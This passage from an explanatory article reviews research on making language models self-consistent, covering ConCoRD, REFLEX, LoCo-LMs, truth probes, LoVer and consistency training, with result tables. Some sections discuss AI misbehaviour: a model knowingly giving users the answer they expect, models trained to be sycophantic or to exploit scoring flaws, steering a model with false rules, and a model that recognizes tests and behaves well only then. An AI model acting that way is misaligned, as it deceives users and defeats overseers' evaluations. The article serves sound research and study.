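| Base model alone | 65.6% | 36.0% | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| ConCoRD | 70.6% | 40.9% | 80.4% | 54.8% |
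| Best possible choice | 82.4% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 69.0% |

ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain in accuracy for LXMERT and about 20% for ViLT. For LXMERT, it made 576 good flips and 238 bad ones, so about seven in ten were good, nearly the same proportion as for Macaw-3B on BeliefBank.

"Perfect consistency" is the share of groups in which every answer is correct, so it measures accuracy as well as consistency. If a model calls the brown horse black and also denies that it is brown, its answers agree with each other, but the group still counts as a failure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the measure, arguing that ConVQA's designers built the groups so that any wrong answer implies an inconsistency. Even so, the rise in perfect consistency is not separate evidence that the answers are more consistent with each other. It can also exceed the rise in accuracy, as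 it did for ViLT, because correcting the only wrong answer in a group makes the whole group count as perfectly consistent.

The four published examples of mistakes have different causes. In one, the correct answer, "sheet", was not among the candidates. In another, the converter failed to turn a question and answer into a suitable statement, so the relation model could not help replace "background" with "buildings". A third counted as an error only because the answer was "sky" and the reference was "in sky". In the fourth, the base model assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer that ConCoRD changed a correct one to agree with it. Better converters and relation models might prevent the second kind of mistake, but a different solver would not fix the first, because a solver can only choose among the candidates it is given.

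### Adding a fact from outside

ConCoRD can also compare answers with a statement from outside the base model. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on the search questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For each question, they took a sentence with information about the answer from the correct source document and required the solver to treat it as true. The relation model then compared the sentence with each of the base model's four most probable answers. They handled each question separately, so its answers could not affect those to other questions.

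The base models were three sizes of T5 trained to answer such questions. F1 here measures the overlap between the words of the chosen answer and those of the reference answer. On 2,713 test questions, the scores were:

| Base model | Alone | ConCoRD | Best of four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

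The gains of 0.014 to 0.019 are small for a test that supplies a relevant sentence from the correct document, partly because the four candidates often did not include a good answer, as the last column shows. But ConCoRD also achieved only about a fifth to a quarter of the gain possible with those candidates. For T5-3B it made 168 good flips and 69 bad ones, which together affected fewer than one question in ten. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the questions and source sentences were harder for the relation model than the simple statements in the other tests.

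In one successful case, the question was which city was the first capital of Australia. The base model's top answer was Canberra, but its candidates also included Melbourne. According to the source sentence, Melbourne was the first capital after federation in 1901, and ConCoRD changed the answer to Melbourne.

An edit to an answer about when an embryo implants lowered the score. The reference answer was "around 9 days after ovulation", and the source sentence gave both that figure and a range of 6 to 12 days. None of the four candidates matched the reference. Scoring such an edit by shared words can be misleading, because "between 6 and 12 days", which the source supports, would score 0.20, while the incorrect "9 to 18 days" would score 0.44.

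Mitchell and colleagues call this use "test-time model editing" because new information can change a system's answers without retraining. They did not compare it with the simpler option of giving a question-answering model both the sentence and the question. That model could have written an answer outside the original four, so the experiment does not show that ConCoRD is a good way to use a known source.

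### Running time and tuning

RC2 solved the MaxSAT problem in an average of less than 4 milliseconds per question on BeliefBank, less than 1 on ConVQA and less than 20 on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, this was less than a tenth of the time that the question-answering and NLI models took. Before each run, ConCoRD kept only the highest-weight copy of each duplicated constraint.

The solver can still be slow despite these averages, because MaxSAT is NP-hard and no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. Mitchell and colleagues set a time limit of 30 seconds for BeliefBank and 10 seconds for ConVQA after the solver had trouble with a batch of questions. Natural Questions needed no limit. In the earlier student project, Agarwal and colleagues stopped their solver after a minute and accepted the best labeling it had found.

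The relation model accounts for more of the computation because it compares many pairs. Ten related questions with two candidate answers each produce 20 statements and 360 ordered pairs of answers to different questions. Twenty such questions produce 1,520 pairs. On Natural Questions, the relation model compares each answer only with the source sentence, so doubling the number of questions doubles the number of comparisons.

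Tuning β requires more care than tuning λ. On ConVQA, some values of β gave poor results whatever the value of λ. The best β also varied widely between tests:

| Test | Tuned β |
|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| ConVQA | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 to 0.11 |

These values do not directly measure how reliable the base models were. A BeliefBank statement can have relations with more than a hundred others, and their combined weight could easily outweigh the base model's confidence if β were low. An answer in Natural Questions is compared only with the source sentence. A value of β that works for small groups of questions may therefore fail for large ones, even with the same two models.

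Mitchell and colleagues say tuning needs a small validation set. They used 1,072 facts for BeliefBank and 1,576 questions for Natural Questions, but 123,746 questions for ConVQA, about eighteen times as many as in its test set. They do not report how few examples would have been enough.

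## What consistency shows about truth

ConCoRD revises a set of related answers without access to the correct ones, so removing contradictions improves accuracy only if the answers that fit together best also tend to be true. On BeliefBank they usually were, since more than seven in ten of ConCoRD's changes to Macaw-3B's answers were corrections. Whether this holds on other subjects depends largely on whether a model's errors are isolated or connected.

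### Consistent, accurate, truthful and honest

Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997. Suppose a model learned from older atlases and answers every question about the country as if Almaty were still the capital. Its answers are consistent but inaccurate. Accuracy also differs from truthfulness and honesty. A model is truthful if what it says is true, so replying "I don't know" lowers its accuracy without making it untruthful. It is honest if it says what it believes.

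The model with the old atlases may be honest, but it is not truthful about the capital. Another model might have learned about the move and still answer Almaty because the user seems to expect it. That model would be dishonest, but if it always answered Almaty, its answers would be just as consistent as the first model's.

Testing a model for honesty requires a stronger notion of belief than the one used so far. If a belief is whatever a model affirms when asked, the model cannot say anything it does not believe. Researchers therefore need evidence of what the model represents as true, beyond the answers it gives.

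Mitchell and colleagues begin by saying that trustworthy AI systems should be self-consistent, but they measure accuracy and consistency, not honesty. They also point out that contradictory answers make it hard to tell what a model's "true" belief is. ConCoRD does not resolve that difficulty, because its solver can return an answer that the base model rated as less likely, and that answer may be true without being what the base model believes.

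### When agreement is evidence

True statements never contradict each other, while a false statement may contradict true statements or other false ones. Consistency is therefore some evidence of truth, and the strength of that evidence depends on the pattern of errors.

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions whose correct answers must match, such as whether bats are mammals and whether the class of mammals includes bats, and gets each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When the answers agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94%. But if the model always gets both right or both wrong, its answers always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

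ConCoRD also relies on the base model being less confident when it is wrong. In the earlier example about capitals, the model only slightly preferred Tbilisi to Kabul for Afghanistan, so the solver corrected that answer. Suppose instead that it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.95 for Afghanistan and only 0.6 for Georgia, with the same 0.9 probability of a contradiction:

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Calculation | Score |
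|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 19 × 1.5 × 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.053 × 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Tbilisi | another city | 19 × 0.67 | 12.7 |
| Kabul | another city | 0.053 × 0.67 | 0.04 |

With β at 0.5, the solver keeps the error about Afghanistan and discards the correct answer about Georgia, so the answers are now consistent but both wrong. Tuning β would not help, because above about 0.74 the solver leaves the contradiction in place, and no value above zero produces the correct pair.

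Asking more questions might help. Suppose the base model also gives three correct answers that each contradict the claim that Tbilisi is the Afghan capital, such as one that places the Afghan parliament in Kabul. Suppose too that each contradiction has a probability of 0.9 and that the model assigns these answers enough confidence for the solver to keep them. The penalties then reduce the wrong pair's score by a factor of 1,000, and the correct pair wins. But if the model's other answers had also mixed up the two cities, they would have supported the error.

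### Rules from the model itself

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system built on top of an unchanged language model that automatically generates many such related statements. REFLEX turns each candidate answer to a question into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would together imply it. For "giraffes give live birth", the model generated "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". Because a rule can have several premises, REFLEX can represent the kind of three-statement conflict that ConCoRD's pairwise relations miss.

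REFLEX then queries the model on whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion. It repeats the process for the premises, up to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of every statement. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question. A MaxSAT solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, based on the model's confidence in each statement and rule.

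In the published example, the model affirmed that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and it was more confident about spiders. But it also affirmed that spiders do not give live birth. The solver changed the answer about spiders to false, which left giraffes, the correct answer.

Across three collections of questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed about level. This result separates consistency from accuracy more clearly than BeliefBank does, because most of BeliefBank's labels came from the same rules that defined its consistency score. Most statements in a REFLEX network are not candidate answers, so the network can become more consistent without changing the final answer. The rules also come from the same model as the answers, so a misconception can affect both. The network is still useful when accuracy does not improve, because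 it gives the user a chain of reasons that the model rates as true and that the user can check for mistakes.

### Training on rules and labeled facts

Accuracy rose along with consistency when Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on written rules, and the trained model scored higher than ConCoRD on BeliefBank. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report the same comparison in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* and call the trained models LoCo-LMs.

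The two systems did not have the same information. ConCoRD used BeliefBank's tuning facts only to choose β and λ and never used the written rules. The LoCo-LM learned from the rules and from the labels of most of those facts. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that it did well on new animals and plants because the facts about them resembled those in training. The comparison shows what a developer can gain from rules and labels, but it does not show that training beats a solver given the same information. The trained model was faster, completing the test in about 2,400 seconds, compared with about 3,700 for ConCoRD.

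The labels matter because a model can satisfy a rule without learning anything true. For example, it can satisfy the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal" by labeling "a daffodil is a flower" false. Calanzone and colleagues noted in 2024 that training on self-consistency alone can therefore make a model less factual. They combined each rule with a known fact, in this case that a daffodil is a flower, so that the model could satisfy both only by also labeling "a daffodil is mortal" true.

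The 2025 paper also reports scores for Llama 2, a general seven-billion-parameter language model, after training on different kinds of rules. The scores below are averages over four wordings of the questions. Negation consistency is the share of cases in which the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

| Training | F1 on facts | If-then consistency | Negation consistency |
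|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| If-then rules with known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model in the third row got nearly every fact right and almost never broke an if-then rule, yet it gave the same answer to almost every statement and its negation. It would say yes to both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Its F1 stayed high because the test of facts did not include the negated versions. A high consistency score therefore measures only how well a model follows the rules used to compute it. Those rules can also be wrong, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on false rules to steer it toward chosen conclusions.

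### Searching inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for what a model represents as true, whatever it says. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. It then trains a probe, a simple function that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and gives the probability that a statement is true. The training uses no labels. As Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, describe it, the probe minimizes

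$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its probabilities for the two statements. The squared sum favors probabilities that add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it would allow the probe to give 0.5 to everything. The minimum favors a definite choice, but on its own it would allow a probability of 0 for everything.

A probe that detects truth satisfies both conditions, but so does one that gets every answer backwards, and so can one that detects some other feature. For example, a probe could answer yes to every question about animals and no to every other question. It would give one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0, so its loss would be zero, although it had learned only to recognize animals.

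Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and show that it matters in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each example at random, the search often found a probe for which word had been added. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it often found a probe for that opinion. Truth satisfies negation consistency, but other features that a model represents can satisfy it too.

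Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with LoVer, a system that uses a model's activations to choose among several of its solutions to a problem. They pair each solution with the claims "This is a true answer" and "This is a false answer", and train a small network on three conditions:

- The two claims about a solution must have opposite truth values.
- Solutions with the same final answer must be equally likely to be correct.
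- Exactly one of the different final answers must be correct.

When they removed the last condition, the network tended to call every solution true. This satisfied the other two conditions but made the network useless for choosing an answer.

With all three conditions, LoVer was on average 3.3 percentage points more accurate than picking the most frequent answer. On school math problems with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 80.0%, compared with 76.0% for the most frequent answer and 83.2% for the same network trained on correct labels. Some of this success came from counting, because LoVer adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. When it used only the best solution for each answer, it did no better on average than picking the most frequent answer. LoVer also assumes that at least one solution is correct. If none is, the last condition favors a wrong answer,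 much as ConCoRD's solver must choose a wrong answer when the right one is not a candidate.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Predictability alone would favor giving every example the same label, so they add logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be correct. They then fine-tune the model on the labels the algorithm finds.

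On math answers and common misconceptions, this method worked about as well as training on the correct labels. For judging chatbot responses, it worked better than training on labels from crowd workers. These results are good evidence that the way a model groups examples often matches the truth. But the method can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that the most prominent one may not be truth.

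### Stable answers that collapse

Recent models rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, but this is weak evidence that they hold an answer firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other AI agents agreed on Palis.

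Xu and colleagues propose a measure that also covers questions about related facts, such as other parts of Viana's career. The model answers each question many times, and the score is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\hat{p}_1 \, \hat{p}_2 \cdots \hat{p}_m\right)^{1/m},$$

where each $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers to one question and *m* is the number of related questions. One weak spot lowers the score sharply. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right 90%, 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, the score is 0.52, although the average of those four shares is 0.70.

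They tested the measure on questions that a model had always answered correctly, with about eight related questions for each. One test showed the model a discussion in which other agents gave a wrong answer or talked about the wrong person or thing. The table compares the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the 35% of questions with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest:

| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
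|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Correct answers were clearly more stable when the model also knew the surrounding facts, although even the best-supported ones were not fully stable. The measure counts correct answers, so it requires an answer key for every related question. The result therefore does not establish that answers of unknown quality are true because they agree with each other. A well-connected false belief might be just as hard to change.

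### Training for consistency

*Position*, the 2026 paper that attributes contradictions to training each answer separately, proposes adding a consistency score to ordinary training. The score is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not, so a model that contradicts itself in 30% of groups averages −0.3. A developer would multiply this average by a chosen weight and add it to the usual objective. The usual objective is still needed because a model trained only for consistency could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overly cautious answers. According to the paper, too much consistency could also hurt on tasks where a good answer depends on context.

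Another objection is that developers would still have to specify which answers should agree. The paper replies that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than producing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is often true, but some relations can't be checked without outside facts. One of the paper's examples is training a model's stated confidence to match its success rate, which requires knowing which answers were correct.

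The paper treats sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, as a form of inconsistency because the answer changes with the user's opinion. It suggests training models to give the same answer whatever the user seems to believe. But it also cites evidence that consistency training can make sycophancy worse.

That evidence comes from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For sycophancy, they first fine-tuned models on math problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The test was whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. The results differed by type of misbehavior:

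| Misbehavior | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehavior after narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

One of the methods trains a model to give the same answer to a prompt with a biasing cue as to a neutral version. This helps if the neutral answer is sound, but these models were already so sycophantic that their neutral answers often were too, and training on those answers reinforced the sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that earlier work with normally trained models had found the opposite, because those models' neutral answers usually were not sycophantic. Their own results also varied with the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but hardly changed in the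 instruction-tuned versions.

A control experiment suggests that consistency explains only part of the improvements. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single answer the model itself had given to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, exploitation of scoring flaws still fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed. One of the consistency methods, in which the models revised their own drafts before training, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. The misbehavior in these experiments was artificial, so the size of the effect in deployed models is unknown.

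*Position* proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behavior, but acknowledges that consistent behavior and explanations do not guarantee honesty. People may accept a plausible explanation that is false. A model trained to be consistent across many situations might also develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. *Position* answers that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations. Both answers depend on the checks including the situations in which the model would behave differently.
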